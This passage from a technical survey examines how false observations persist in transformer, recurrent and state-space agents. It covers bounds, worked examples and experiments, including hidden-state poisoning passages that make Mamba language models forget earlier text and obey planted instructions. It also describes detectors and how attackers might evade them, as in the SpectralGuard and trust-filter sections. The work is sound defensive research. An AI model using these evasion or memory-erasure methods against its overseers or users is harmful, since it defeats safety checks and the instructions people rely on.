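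Emadi removes the dependence on length by measuring only the output that moves most. An attention output is a weighted average, so if every item in the window moves by at most δ while the weights stay fixed, no output moves by more than δ, however many items there are. The full bound adds a term for shifting weights. That term has no factor of n, but it isn't small. In a network 768 numbers wide with 64 per head, like BERT, it includes a factor of 192, which is then multiplied by factors for the sizes of the inputs and weight matrices. Converting the result back to the Euclidean measure can add a factor of √n, so the two results are consistent.

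Another option is to change the architecture. Kim and colleagues scored items by their distance from the query instead of by a product, which gives a finite constant for inputs of any size, though the Euclidean bound still grows like √n·log n. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a Euclidean bound that does not depend on length for heads that use Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the table of weights by column as well as by row. This limits the total weight that one item can receive from all the positions that attend to it. However, perfect balance is useless under a causal mask, because every token ends up attending only to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, which uses up all the weight it can receive, so the second token must also attend only to itself, and so on.

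Each of these bounds applies to a single layer. The standard bound for a stack of layers is the product of their constants, so a magnification of 3 per layer becomes more than 500,000 after twelve layers. This growth is a serious obstacle to using the bounds in proofs about whole policies.

A low local constant can also be misleading when measured after the corruption. Emadi proved that the exact response of the weights to small score changes is proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the total weight of whichever group of items comes closest to holding half. The median of this quantity stayed close to its maximum of 1 throughout the training runs, even as attention became more concentrated. But if a single false item holds 96% of the weight, the quantity drops to about 0.15. The layer then looks stable because small changes in the uncorrupted observations shift almost no weight away from the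 false one.

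## Comparison with recurrent policies that forget by decay

A recurrent policy keeps only part of its old state at each update, so the effect of a false observation fades gradually rather than ending when the observation leaves a window. If every update keeps 75% of the old state, 32% of the false reading's first effect remains after four steps and 1% after sixteen, but the effect never reaches zero. A policy that averages its last four observations gives the false reading the same weight for four steps and then none. Which pattern does less harm depends on how the agent moves while the reading still affects it.

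### One false reading in two controllers

Suppose a robot should stay on the centre line of a corridor. Its distance from the line at step t is x(t), its steering correction is u(t), and

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

Without steering, the distance shrinks by 10% a step. The robot starts on the line. Its sensor reading y(t) is accurate at every step except step 0, when it is 1 instead of 0. The two policies are:

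window: u(t) = −0.5 × the mean of the last four readings

recurrent: m(t) = 0.75m(t−1) + 0.25y(t), and u(t) = −0.5m(t)

All readings before step 0 were 0, and so was m. Both policies give the newest reading a weight of 0.25, so their first move is the same. The false reading's weights also add up to 1 over time in both policies.

| Step | Position, window policy | Position, recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|
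| 1 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.222 | −0.191 |
| 3 | −0.281 | −0.206 |
| 4 | −0.300 | −0.186 |
| 5 | −0.154 | −0.144 |
| 6 | −0.019 | −0.095 |
| 8 | +0.119 | −0.008 |
| 10 | +0.058 | +0.036 |

At step 3 the window holds the false reading of 1 and three accurate readings, all negative. The mean of the four is still +0.09, so the policy steers further in the wrong direction, and the error peaks at 0.30 at step 4, just as the false reading leaves the window. The mean then drops to −0.23 and the robot turns back sharply. The recurrent policy's memory is already close to zero at step 3, because the false reading has faded while the accurate ones came in, and its error peaks at 0.21.

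The exact cut-off at step 4 ends only the direct effect of the corrupted reading. The robot is still 0.30 off the line, and then overshoots to the other side because its window is full of accurate readings from places it has left. After that, both policies' errors shrink by about 18% a step on average. The window policy's error stays below 0.01 from step 20, and the recurrent policy's from step 16.

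Both policies are linear, so the effects of several false readings add up. An attacker who can shift every reading by up to ε in either direction can therefore push the robot at most about 1.68ε off the line under the window policy and 1.25ε under the recurrent one. If the sensor always reads too high by ε, the robot settles 0.83ε off the line under either policy.

Other settings change the ranking:

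| Policy | Largest error | Reached at step | Error stays below 0.01 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 | 0.41 | 2 | step 8 |
| Window of 4 | 0.30 | 4 | step 20 |
| Window of 10 | 0.17 | 6 | after step 100 |
| Recurrent, keeps 30% | 0.35 | 1 | step 8 |
| Recurrent, keeps 75% | 0.21 | 3 | step 16 |
| Recurrent, keeps 90% | 0.13 | 5 | step 25 |

With a shorter window or a slower decay, the window policy recovers sooner than the recurrent one, but its peak error is still higher. Reversing the ranking on peak error requires a longer window or a faster decay. In both families, a longer memory makes the error smaller but longer-lasting. Memory length therefore matters at least as much here as whether the memory ends abruptly.

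The window of ten does badly on duration because of stale readings. The robot swings to 0.15 on the other side of the line at step 16, six steps after the false reading has gone, and is still 0.12 off the line at step 25. Shortening the window would help, provided the agent doesn't need the older observations.

### When old observations can safely go

An agent that cannot see everything can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. A filter updates this belief after each observation using Bayes' rule. The ideal belief uses the whole history. If the agent computes its belief from only the last N steps, how much it loses depends on how fast the filter forgets its initial belief.

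Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, proved that the loss shrinks at least as fast as α^N, where

α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q))

and α must be below 1. To find δ(T), take two positions the robot might be in, work out where it could be one step later from each, and add up the probability that the two forecasts share. δ(T) is the smallest such overlap for any pair of positions and any action. δ(Q) is the same measure for the sensor readings that two positions produce. With δ(T) = 0.6 and δ(Q) = 0.5, α is 0.6, and ten steps of memory bring α^N down to 0.006. If δ(T) is above one half, any sensor will do, because motion that scrambles the robot's position soon makes old observations worthless.

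The theorem applies only to agents that heavily discount the future. With the paper's general constants, the discount factor must be below one fifth. Another theorem in the paper allows higher discount factors, but its bound depends on the largest disagreement between beliefs over all possible sequences of readings, and that disagreement may not shrink as the window grows.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, make no assumption about motion and rely on the sensor instead. They require that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the readings they predict differ by at least γ times that amount. A sensor that reports the true position half the time and a random one otherwise has γ = 1/2. Now let one filter know the correct starting belief and another start from complete ignorance. After t steps of the same readings, the expected gap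 between them is at most

(1 − γ⁴)^t × S

where S is the number of states. With γ = 1/2 and 100 positions, the gap is certain to be below 0.01 only after 143 steps, so the guarantee is loose. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result with an alternative window length that grows with 1/γ² instead of 1/γ⁴, at the price of an extra logarithmic factor.

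These theorems measure how much good information a short window discards, assuming that the observations inside the window are accurate. How long a false observation misleads the policy depends on how far it shifts the belief and how strongly later accurate readings correct it. If a false image makes the true position look 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one, and each later image favours the true position by 3 to 1, the true position becomes the more likely one after seven later images.

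The exception, and the best theoretical case for an exact cut-off, is a belief that rules out the truth completely. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Kara and Yüksel note that later data cannot repair a starting belief that gives no probability to something that can happen. Their finite-window policy avoids this by recomputing its belief from only the recent steps, always starting from a fixed belief that allows every possible state. A false image that excluded the robot's real position would therefore stop affecting the belief once it left the window, whereas a filter running over the whole history might never recover.

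In some tasks, no recent stretch of observations can replace an old one. In the Key-to-Door task, for example, γ is zero for the steps between the key and the door if the rooms there look the same whether or not the agent has the key. Such tasks are common in tests of memory. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of ten games for game-playing agents. A fixed window is enough for only two of the games, and the other eight can depend on the whole episode.

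### A transformer that forgets gradually

A transformer can also be made to forget by decay. The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a linear system from noisy readings, multiplies its previous estimate by a fixed matrix at each step and adds a correction from the latest reading. The influence of an old reading therefore fades geometrically, as in m(t) above.

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, constructed a one-layer transformer that approximates a Kalman filter. Its window holds the last H readings and the transformer's own last H estimates. The network computes the estimate a Kalman filter would make from each stored pair, then averages these estimates, giving the most weight to those closest in value to the newest one. A parameter β sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. Goel and Bartlett proved that, for any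 error ε, a large enough β keeps the transformer's estimates within ε of the Kalman filter's at every step. They proved a similar result for the robot's actual path when a controller acts on the estimates.

In this construction, a false reading leaves the window after H steps, but its effect has no fixed end point because the transformer takes its own earlier estimates as input, and the reading influenced those estimates. When H = 1, the construction is exactly a Kalman filter, so it is effectively a recurrent policy. The architecture alone therefore does not determine whether an agent forgets abruptly or gradually.

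The construction needs very sharp attention. The value of β that suffices grows with H². For a one-dimensional filter that keeps 75% per step, with H = 4 and ε = 0.01, it is about 470,000. Goel and Bartlett prove only that suitable weights exist, and a transformer trained on data may learn something quite different.

### Does decay make an agent safer?

State-space models are the recurrent networks that currently compete with transformers on long texts. At each token they multiply the old state by factors between 0 and 1 and add a contribution from the new token. In Mamba, the best-known design, these factors depend on the token, so the model can keep more of its state after an important passage and less after filler.

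Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that a token's influence on a state space layer's output falls exponentially with distance. This decay can still be slow, because its rate depends on the largest per-step decay factor. Influence halves in about 69 steps if that factor is 0.99, and in about 693 if it is 0.999.

They also tested how decay affects corrupted input. They replaced some pixels in small images with random noise, fed the images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and had the models sort them into ten classes, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

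| Model | Accuracy, no noise | Noise on first 32 pixels | Noise on last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Noise a thousand tokens before the answer barely affected Mamba's accuracy, but noise in the last 3% of the sequence reduced it almost to chance. The transformer was more vulnerable to early noise than to late noise, and it lost far less accuracy in its worst case. When an agent acts at every step, each false observation is the most recent one at some point. A Mamba-like policy might therefore make one very bad decision where a transformer makes many that are slightly worse than normal. Which is preferable depends on whether a single bad action can be undone. This is only an analogy, since the tested models gave one answer at the end and took no actions.

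The same decay removes useful information. When the researchers hid a statement in a long document, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model found it less often when it was nearer the beginning, while a comparable transformer did about equally well wherever it was placed. Their remedy fixes one of the model's factors at 1 and another at 0. The factor of 1 improves recall because that part of the state never fades. By the same reasoning, a false item written there would not fade either.

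*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) suggests that deep versions of an ordinary Mamba model can also favour the earliest items, as transformers do, so their memory may not simply decay with distance.

Experiments with trained agents give further reason for doubt. Wang, He and colleagues studied games in which the current screen contains everything the agent needs, so a sensible policy would ignore earlier screens. They measured how much a small change to each earlier screen would alter the agent's estimates of future reward. In every game and with all seven types of memory, screens from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial effect, so training had not taught the agents to forget what they did not need. When they added noise to a single past screen, an agent with a state-space memory changed its preferred actions well after the noise had gone. Shuffling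 the first few screens also disturbed later decisions, including those of a transformer agent in a pole-balancing game.

### Erasing good information

In the corridor example, no reading can change the 75% figure. Mamba's factors depend on its input, so whoever supplies the input has some control over what the model forgets. If a hostile passage lowers a factor to 0.3 for ten tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the earlier state survives in that part of the memory. The passage may later fade too, but the agent can recover the information it displaced only by observing it again. A transformer can still read the earlier tokens directly as long as they are in its window.

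Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether a short hostile passage can make a model lose information it read earlier. The models read a summary of a scientific paper, a hostile passage and six unrelated summaries, then answered true-or-false questions about the first summary. Their accuracy was scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this score fell by 62% on average across seven hostile passages.

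The effect is smaller than that figure suggests. The model's accuracy fell from about 62% without an attack to about 55% with one. Five of the seven passages caused a statistically clear loss of 5 to 8 percentage points. A transformer of the same size lost nothing on average, but its accuracy was already close to chance without an attack. SmolLM3 is a better control because it is a transformer that scored 1.0 without attacks and averaged 0.998 with them. No equally capable Mamba model was available for comparison.

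Mixing the two architectures helped. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, kept its near-perfect score against all seven passages. One optimized passage did reduce it to guessing, but that passage contained a special control token and also worked against a pure transformer, so the result is weak evidence about recurrence.

Le Mercier and colleagues also placed such passages before planted instructions that the model should ignore. The attacks' success score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, but fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for a 70-billion-parameter one. They interpret this as a weakness of the recurrent layers. However, one type of passage, used alone, raised success by about 46% in both Jamba and the larger Llama, so it is hard to separate lost memory from ordinary susceptibility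 to instructions.

None of these tests involved an agent taking actions. For such an agent, the danger would be forgetting an earlier restriction. If the delivery robot's instructions say not to enter the storeroom, an attacker only needs to make it forget that instruction, without making it believe anything false.

### Detecting an erased memory

Two proposed detectors look inside the network for signs of erasure. Each has a reported F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

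In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) run each document through a Mamba model before the main model reads it, and use a classifier to check for unusual internal activity at each token. On 2,483 résumés, with 15 kinds of hostile passage, the F1 score was 0.993 for whole documents and 0.959 for individual tokens. When they trained the classifier on some kinds of passage and tested it on structurally different ones, the document score averaged 0.916, with a low of 0.822. They did not test attackers who know about the detector. At 1,032 tokens a second, checking a 41,000-token document takes about 40 seconds.

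*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors a model's decay factors. In the paper's strongest attack, on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the largest factor fell from an average of 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy fell from 72% to 20%. A detector that monitored all 24 layers reached an F1 score of 0.961, or 0.842 against attackers who knew how it worked. A version that monitored one layer scored only 0.619 and 0.370, respectively. The full detector also flagged 6% of harmless prompts, so if one prompt in a thousand is hostile, it would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

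Bonetto proves that the detector catches every effective attack, assuming that an attack must lower the largest factor to do damage. He acknowledges that this assumption is unproved, since an attack might corrupt selected parts of the state without changing the largest factor. His supporting experiment is also puzzling, because capping the factor at 0.99 in every layer cut accuracy from 100% to zero, even though the factor averaged less than 0.99 in his undisturbed runs. The cap may have damaged the model in some way other than shortening its memory.

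## Experiments on decision transformers with corrupted context

The theorems limit how long a false observation can influence an agent, but they don't show how a trained decision transformer responds to one. It might disregard a false frame, or it might act on that frame until it leaves the context window. Of the five studies with evidence on this, only one places a false item in an otherwise accurate history and then examines a later action.

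### One false frame and a turn four steps later

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) studied a small decision transformer that plays a memory game on a grid. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, then walks forward four steps to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for turning towards the object that matches the first one. On the best route it sees the first object only once, so at the junction its only record of that object is the first frame in its window.

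Bloom and Bailey edited only the first frame of the history. The simplest edit replaced the key with a ball, or the ball with a key. In most setups, the model then reversed its preference between left and right at the junction, four steps after the false frame.

A subtler edit left the true object in place and added two objects of the other kind. If the agent had started beside a key, its first frame now contained one key and two balls, a combination that never occurred in the training data. Bloom and Bailey predicted from the network's internals that this would work. The model represents each frame as the sum of learned vectors for the objects and colours at each grid position. Among the vectors for keys and balls where the first object can appear, they found a direction that separates keys from balls regardless of position. If a key counts as +1 along this direction and a ball as −1, one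 key and two balls add up to −1, the same as a single ball.

They measured the model's preference at the junction as its score for turning left minus its score for turning right, and calculated how much of a true swap the edit reproduced:

share of the swap = (preference after the edit − original preference) / (preference after a true swap − original preference)

Adding both objects produced 0.80 to 0.90 of the preference change caused by a true swap in most cases, and 0.92 at most. If the original preference is +2 and a true swap brings it to −2, a share of 0.85 brings it to −1.4. The agent then turns the wrong way, with only slightly less confidence than after a true swap.

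Adding one object had a less regular effect. In about half the cases it produced roughly half the change, and in some it did almost nothing. In one set-up, a key at one position had 43% of the effect of both keys together, while a key at the other position had 3%. When Bloom and Bailey changed only the key-or-ball direction in the first frame's vector, without adding any object, the preference changed much as it had with the added objects, which supports their explanation. The edits also worked on a second model with a slightly different design, where the effect was closer to a true swap and sometimes exceeded it.

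On the four steps before the junction, the correct move is forward whichever object the agent saw. A monitor that compared each action with the correct one would probably detect no error until the turn. A false observation can therefore have no visible effect for several steps and then determine an important action.

This experiment is the most direct but a narrow demonstration of persistence in a decision transformer. The context window of about ten steps held the whole walk, so the false frame never left it. Bloom and Bailey supplied the walk and measured the preference at one decision, so the experiment did not test closed-loop behavior. Both models were small and learned from the same data. Reversing the remembered object did not reverse the turn for one arrangement of the targets when the highest return was requested, so even a model this small did not always follow the simple rule.

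### What a short window costs

A window of four steps would have removed the false frame before the junction, but it would also have removed the true frame in every normal run, leaving the agent to guess. Atari games seem to depend less on old observations, but shortening the window hurt performance there too. Chen and colleagues compared their usual decision transformer with a version limited to a context of one step (K = 1). On their scale, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player.

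| Game | K = 30 (50 for Pong) | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 |

In Pong, the score fell from slightly above the professional's to almost the level of random play. Each score is an average over three training runs. The Breakout scores varied a lot between runs, but the drops in Breakout and Pong are too large to be explained by that variation. Qbert shows no clear difference.

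The size of the loss is surprising because each Atari "state" already combines several consecutive frames, so the input shows which way the ball is moving even with K = 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that, because the training data comes from many policies of different quality, earlier actions may also help the model identify which policy it is imitating. If so, a corrupted history could make the model imitate a weaker policy even when the current state is represented correctly. They did not corrupt any inputs in this experiment, so it does not test that possibility.

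The comparison is also too coarse for choosing a window length. It includes no lengths between 1 and 30, so a window of five or ten might have kept most of the benefit. If the history mainly improves learning, which Chen and colleagues also consider possible, some of the drop in performance may come from training with a short window rather than acting with one.

### Corrupted training data and corrupted observations

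Robustness claims for decision transformers often concern corrupted training data. This differs from a false observation in the context window, because an agent trained on corrupted data may still receive accurate observations when it acts.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, studied both. For the main experiments they corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards in recorded trajectories, trained several methods on the result, and ran the agents in a clean environment. The tasks covered simulated walking robots, a robot arm in a kitchen, and a robot hand. With random corruption, the average scores were:

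| Corrupted part of the training data | Behaviour cloning | Decision transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 27.2 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Actions | 26.6 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Rewards | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.5 |

Behaviour cloning here trains an ordinary network to imitate the recorded action from the current state alone. The Robust Decision Transformer is Xu and colleagues' own method, with K = 20. It randomly blanks some numbers in each token's vector during training, gives less weight to examples with unusually large errors, and replaces suspicious actions and rewards in the data with its own predictions.

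The decision transformer uses history, which behaviour cloning does not, but it also has a different architecture and receives a return-to-go, so the gap between the two methods can't be attributed to history alone. When Xu and colleagues varied these factors separately, longer histories helped in the kitchen tasks, where rewards are rare. The walking tasks showed a different trend and depended more on the return-to-go. History therefore explains part of the gap on some tasks, and even there the experiment shows only that it helped a model learn from bad data.

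Xu and colleagues also took agents trained on corrupted data and disturbed their observations at test time. They either added random noise or generated 50 random variants of the current state and chose the one that most changed the action of a separately trained policy. The Robust Decision Transformer's scores stayed stable up to the largest disturbance, while those of the ordinary decision transformer dropped significantly. Xu and colleagues report these results only as curves and only for the kitchen and robot-hand tasks, leaving the walking robots for later work.

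This result is encouraging for constant sensor noise but is weak evidence of robustness to a deliberate attack on the context window. The separate policy reads only the current state, so the attack wasn't optimized to mislead a transformer several steps later. The design also can't isolate persistence, because when every observation is slightly wrong, an error in an action may come from the newest observation, the older ones, or both.

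Two results from Xu and colleagues bear on the idea of repairing a corrupted history. Blanking whole states during training, as the earlier method DeFog does to prepare for missing frames, worked less well than blanking parts of the vectors. They attribute this to lost information, because corrupted trajectories have less redundancy. Scores also fell when they let the model replace suspicious states in the training data with its own predictions. A kitchen state has 60 numbers and an action only 9, so states are harder to predict, and a model trained on corrupted data predicts them even less accurately. They tested replacement only on training data, but an agent trying to repair its context while acting would face the same difficulty.

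### Accurate histories that mislead the policy

A prediction that is too inaccurate to replace an observation may still help detect a problem in the history. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions this way, to detect histories in which every observation is accurate but the sequence as a whole is unlike anything in the training data.

As a decision transformer acts, its context window fills with the results of its own actions instead of recorded behaviour. After some unusual actions, the policy must continue a history unlike any training example, and its next action may make that history even more unusual. Gautam and colleagues call this rollout context mismatch.

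To detect it, they trained a separate network to predict the next state from the history and the chosen action. They averaged its squared error over the last ten steps and compared the average with a threshold based on recorded trajectories. In a simulated maze, the error of an ordinary decision transformer rose above the threshold and stayed there for long stretches, which became more common later in the episode. A few surprising events would have produced isolated spikes instead.

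The remedy varies how much history the policy uses. At each step, the same trained model proposes four actions, based on the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps respectively. The method keeps a running average of prediction error for each length and rejects every length whose average is above the threshold. A critic, a network that estimates future reward, then picks the best of the remaining actions. If no length passes, the agent uses only the current step.

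Each prediction has the same current state, action, and target next state, and only the length of the history differs. If the prediction is poor with a 20-step history but good with a 5-step history, the older steps must cause the error. An unfamiliar state would be hard to predict with any history length, so this comparison distinguishes it from a misleading history.

Gautam and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives in two mazes, using the same trained model and critic. "Hard reset" uses the full history but switches to only the current step whenever the error exceeds the threshold. "Critic only" uses the critic to choose among all four lengths without rejecting any. The "high error" columns give the share of steps at which the error of the history in use exceeded the threshold.

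| Rule | Small maze: score | High error | Medium maze: score | High error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context (20 steps) | 85.9 | 25.7% | 56.3 | 30.1% |
| Hard reset | 83.2 | 9.8% | 58.2 | 11.5% |
| Critic only | 87.1 | 24.1% | 60.1 | 28.7% |
| Trust-filtered | 91.3 | 7.9% | 68.6 | 8.6% |

The scores are better evidence than the error rates. The trust-filtered rule refuses histories with high error, so it necessarily uses them less often, but this did not guarantee it a higher score. It scored 4.2 points higher than critic-only selection in the small maze and 8.5 points higher in the medium one. The exact margin in the medium maze is uncertain because the paper's main results give a slightly lower score of 66.1 there.

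Hard reset, which discards the whole history when something looks wrong, is the simplest defence against corrupted context, but it did poorly. It cut high-error steps by more than half in both mazes but improved the score in only one. On the walking, robot-hand and kitchen tasks, it scored below full context in 16 of 17 cases. The trust-filtered rule used all four context lengths, including the full 20 steps, and beat critic-only selection in 14 of the same 17 tasks, though often by only a point or two. The trust-filtered rule takes about four times as long per decision because the model runs four times.

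Context drift explains only part of the ordinary decision transformer's poor performance. The transformer scored 8.7 in the medium maze. Training with the critic and the prediction task raised the score to about 56 with the full history in use, and filtering the history added about 12 points.

### Why the threshold carries no guarantee

The threshold in this method comes from split conformal prediction, a technique that can turn held-out data into a guarantee. Suppose there are n scores from held-out recordings, here averages of prediction error, and a chosen risk level α. The threshold is the score at rank

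⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 999 scores and α = 0.05, it is the 950th. If a new score is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, the new one has the same chance of landing at each rank. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 95%.

Gautam and colleagues claim no such coverage, because their scores are not exchangeable. Successive ten-step averages share most of their steps, so they are correlated. The states the agent meets depend on its own earlier actions, and it chooses actions differently from the policy that produced the recordings. The researchers therefore treat the threshold as a heuristic and judge it by its effect on the agent's performance. For future work, they suggest forms of conformal prediction that relax exchangeability.

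Even if exchangeability held, the guarantee would only limit how often the filter rejects a normal history, to about 5%. Safety also requires a limit on how often the filter accepts a corrupted one. The method calculates errors from the states the agent observes, so an attacker could keep the errors low by supplying a smooth and consistent series of false states.

The filter also tends to miss a single false observation, because averaging suppresses isolated spikes. If the error is normally 0.01 and the threshold is 0.02, one bad step raises the ten-step average above the threshold only if its own error exceeds 0.11. The spike drops out of the average after ten steps, but the false observation can stay in a 20-step history for about ten more. During that time, the filter would catch it only if it kept disturbing the predictions. Shortening the average to two steps would make single errors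 easier to detect, but in the mazes this setting reacted to harmless spikes and lowered the score. A 40-step average reacted too late.

### Rewards poisoned in context

Gautam and colleagues' agent received accurate observations throughout. In *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) tested an agent that can never drop the part of its history that an attacker falsifies.

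The agent in these experiments is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer. It trains on many tasks and learns to predict the best action in a new task from a context of earlier actions and their rewards. Its weights stay fixed when it acts, so whatever it learns about the new task comes from that context. Falsified rewards in the context can therefore change its actions. They have no effect on most memoryless policies, which read only the current state and do not use rewards after training.

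In the main test, the agent chooses among five slot machines with different average payouts, each between 0 and 1. It makes 500 choices, and its context window holds all 500 steps. At 40% of the steps, on average, the attacker shifts the reward the agent sees by an amount chosen for that machine. Regret is the total payout lost by not always choosing the best machine. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167, and the regrets reported below range from low to somewhat more than half that.

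| Method | Accurate rewards | Random shifts | Attacker trained against this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 27.2 | 59.4 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 13.0 | 45.4 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 19.1 | 94.3 |
| Trimmed-average method | 15.8 | 17.9 | 82.5 |

Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm that chooses each machine according to the probability that it is the best. The trimmed-average method, designed for contaminated data, discards the highest and lowest rewards from each machine. Both did worse than the ordinary transformer under a trained attack.

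Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the transformer adversarially, alongside its attackers, to identify the truly best machine from a record with poisoned rewards. They then tested it against attackers trained on a different copy of the model. Regret fell from 59.4 to 24.2, even though every false reward stayed in the context until the end of the run. Corrupted items in the context therefore need not ruin later decisions if the policy has learned to interpret them.

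The adversarially trained model was also robust to attackers trained against other methods, including Thompson sampling and the trimmed-average method, with regret between about 24 and 30. However, adversarial training increased regret under random shifts from 27.2 to 45.4, and the model's regret was 88.1 against a stronger attacker that adapted to the agent's earlier choices. Training against such attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret with accurate rewards to 21.3. The method also requires someone to supply the correct action during training, which may be impossible in a task that nobody has solved.

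The results were similar in a small grid world with two goals and a window of 200 steps. The attack cut the ordinary transformer's reward from 302 to 140. After adversarial training, the model earned 241 under attack and 266 without the attack.

### When a longer history helps

These studies suggest that a longer history averages out noise under some patterns of corruption and stores errors under others.

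Averaging works best when every observation has a small, independent error and the measured quantity changes slowly. If a single reading is typically off by 0.3, the average of 20 is off by about 0.07. Xu and colleagues applied this kind of constant sensor noise in their random test, and a longer window is most likely to help in this case. They kept the window at 20 steps, so the benefit of a longer window remains an inference from statistics.

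Averaging doesn't remove errors that point the same way. If an attacker subtracts 2 from a machine's reward on 40% of tries, the average settles 0.8 too low, and further tries only make the agent more certain of the wrong figure. A shorter window doesn't help, because about 40% of its rewards are also false. With a long record, an agent can still correct for the attack, because most of the entries are accurate. Given the slot machines' normal spread of 0.3, the median reward would be only about 0.3 too low. An agent with one reading could not make this correction. Whether a transformer makes it depends on its training, as the gap between the two transformers' regrets of 59.4 and 24.2 shows.

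A single false item does the most lasting damage when nothing else in the context window contains information about the same fact, as in the key-and-ball game. Adding more frames of empty corridor would not help the model detect an error in the first frame. A shorter window protects such an agent only by dropping the false item, and it would drop accurate instructions in the same way.

Under drift, Gautam and colleagues' agents did best when they could use a long history while it predicted well and a short one when it did not. This supports varying the window's length rather than keeping it permanently short, at least when observations are accurate. The maze experiments included no attacker, but one who knew the selection rule could try to make a false history look trustworthy or an accurate one look suspicious.

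The remaining pattern is one large, isolated error among many accurate and relevant observations, which is the case this subject starts from. None of the five studies tests it, and none varies the context length K under a single-step corruption.

| Study | Corruption while the agent acts | Window lengths compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and Bailey | One frame | None; about 10 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 1 against 30 or 50 |
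| Xu and colleagues | Every observation, at K = 20 | Several, after training on corrupted data |
| Gautam and colleagues | None added | 1, 5, 10 and 20 |
| Sasnauskas and colleagues | 40% of rewards | None; the whole episode |

The missing experiment would take little extra work. Gautam and colleagues already query one trained model with four history lengths, which avoids retraining for each length K and getting a different policy each time. A researcher could falsify one state, keep the rest of a recorded history fixed, and measure the change in the action at each later step for each length. If the context window is rebuilt from raw inputs, the change should fall to exactly zero once the false state leaves the window. The experiment would show how large the change is before then and whether the accurate observations around the false state reduce it. Repeating the test with the agent free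 to act would add the false state's effects through the agent's actions and the resulting changes in the environment. Some experiments on robot policies come closer to this second test because measurement continues after the attack stops.

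## Experiments that remove the corruption and measure what remains

One way to find out how a false observation keeps affecting an agent is to remove it and let the agent continue. Two studies from 2026 do this. The first removes an attack on a robot's cameras but leaves its physical consequences in place. The second removes text from a language model's context window but keeps the cached states that the model computed while the text was there.

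### A robot after the attack stops

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, attacked vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They mainly tested OpenVLA-OFT, using tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The attack was an adversarial patch, a small square of pixels optimized in advance to disturb the policy's output. With the patch in both camera views for the whole episode, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal.

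Those figures combine the effect of misreading the current image with the effect of earlier mistakes that have already put the arm in a bad position. To measure the second effect alone, Wu and colleagues removed the patch partway through and let the same policy continue on clean images, with the same number of steps left in every comparison. The policy issues movements in chunks of eight steps (0.4 seconds), and they removed the patch only between chunks. They measured time from onset, which is when the patch first shifts the action by more than the 95th percentile for random patches at two chunk boundaries in a row.

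A robot might fail after such an attack for uninteresting reasons, so there were three controls besides an undisturbed run:

- The random patch has the same size and position but random pixels. It tests whether hiding part of the view is enough to cause the failures.
- The deviation-matched control has no patch. At each boundary, the researchers measured how far the adversarial patch moved the action, and added a random error of the same average size to the control robot's action. The direction changed every time, so the errors partly cancelled.
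- The fixed-direction control uses the same error sizes but keeps one random direction for the whole episode, so the errors add up.

On LIBERO-Long, the robot then completed the task in these shares of episodes:

| Patch or error removed | Adversarial patch | Fixed direction | Deviation-matched | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
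| 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

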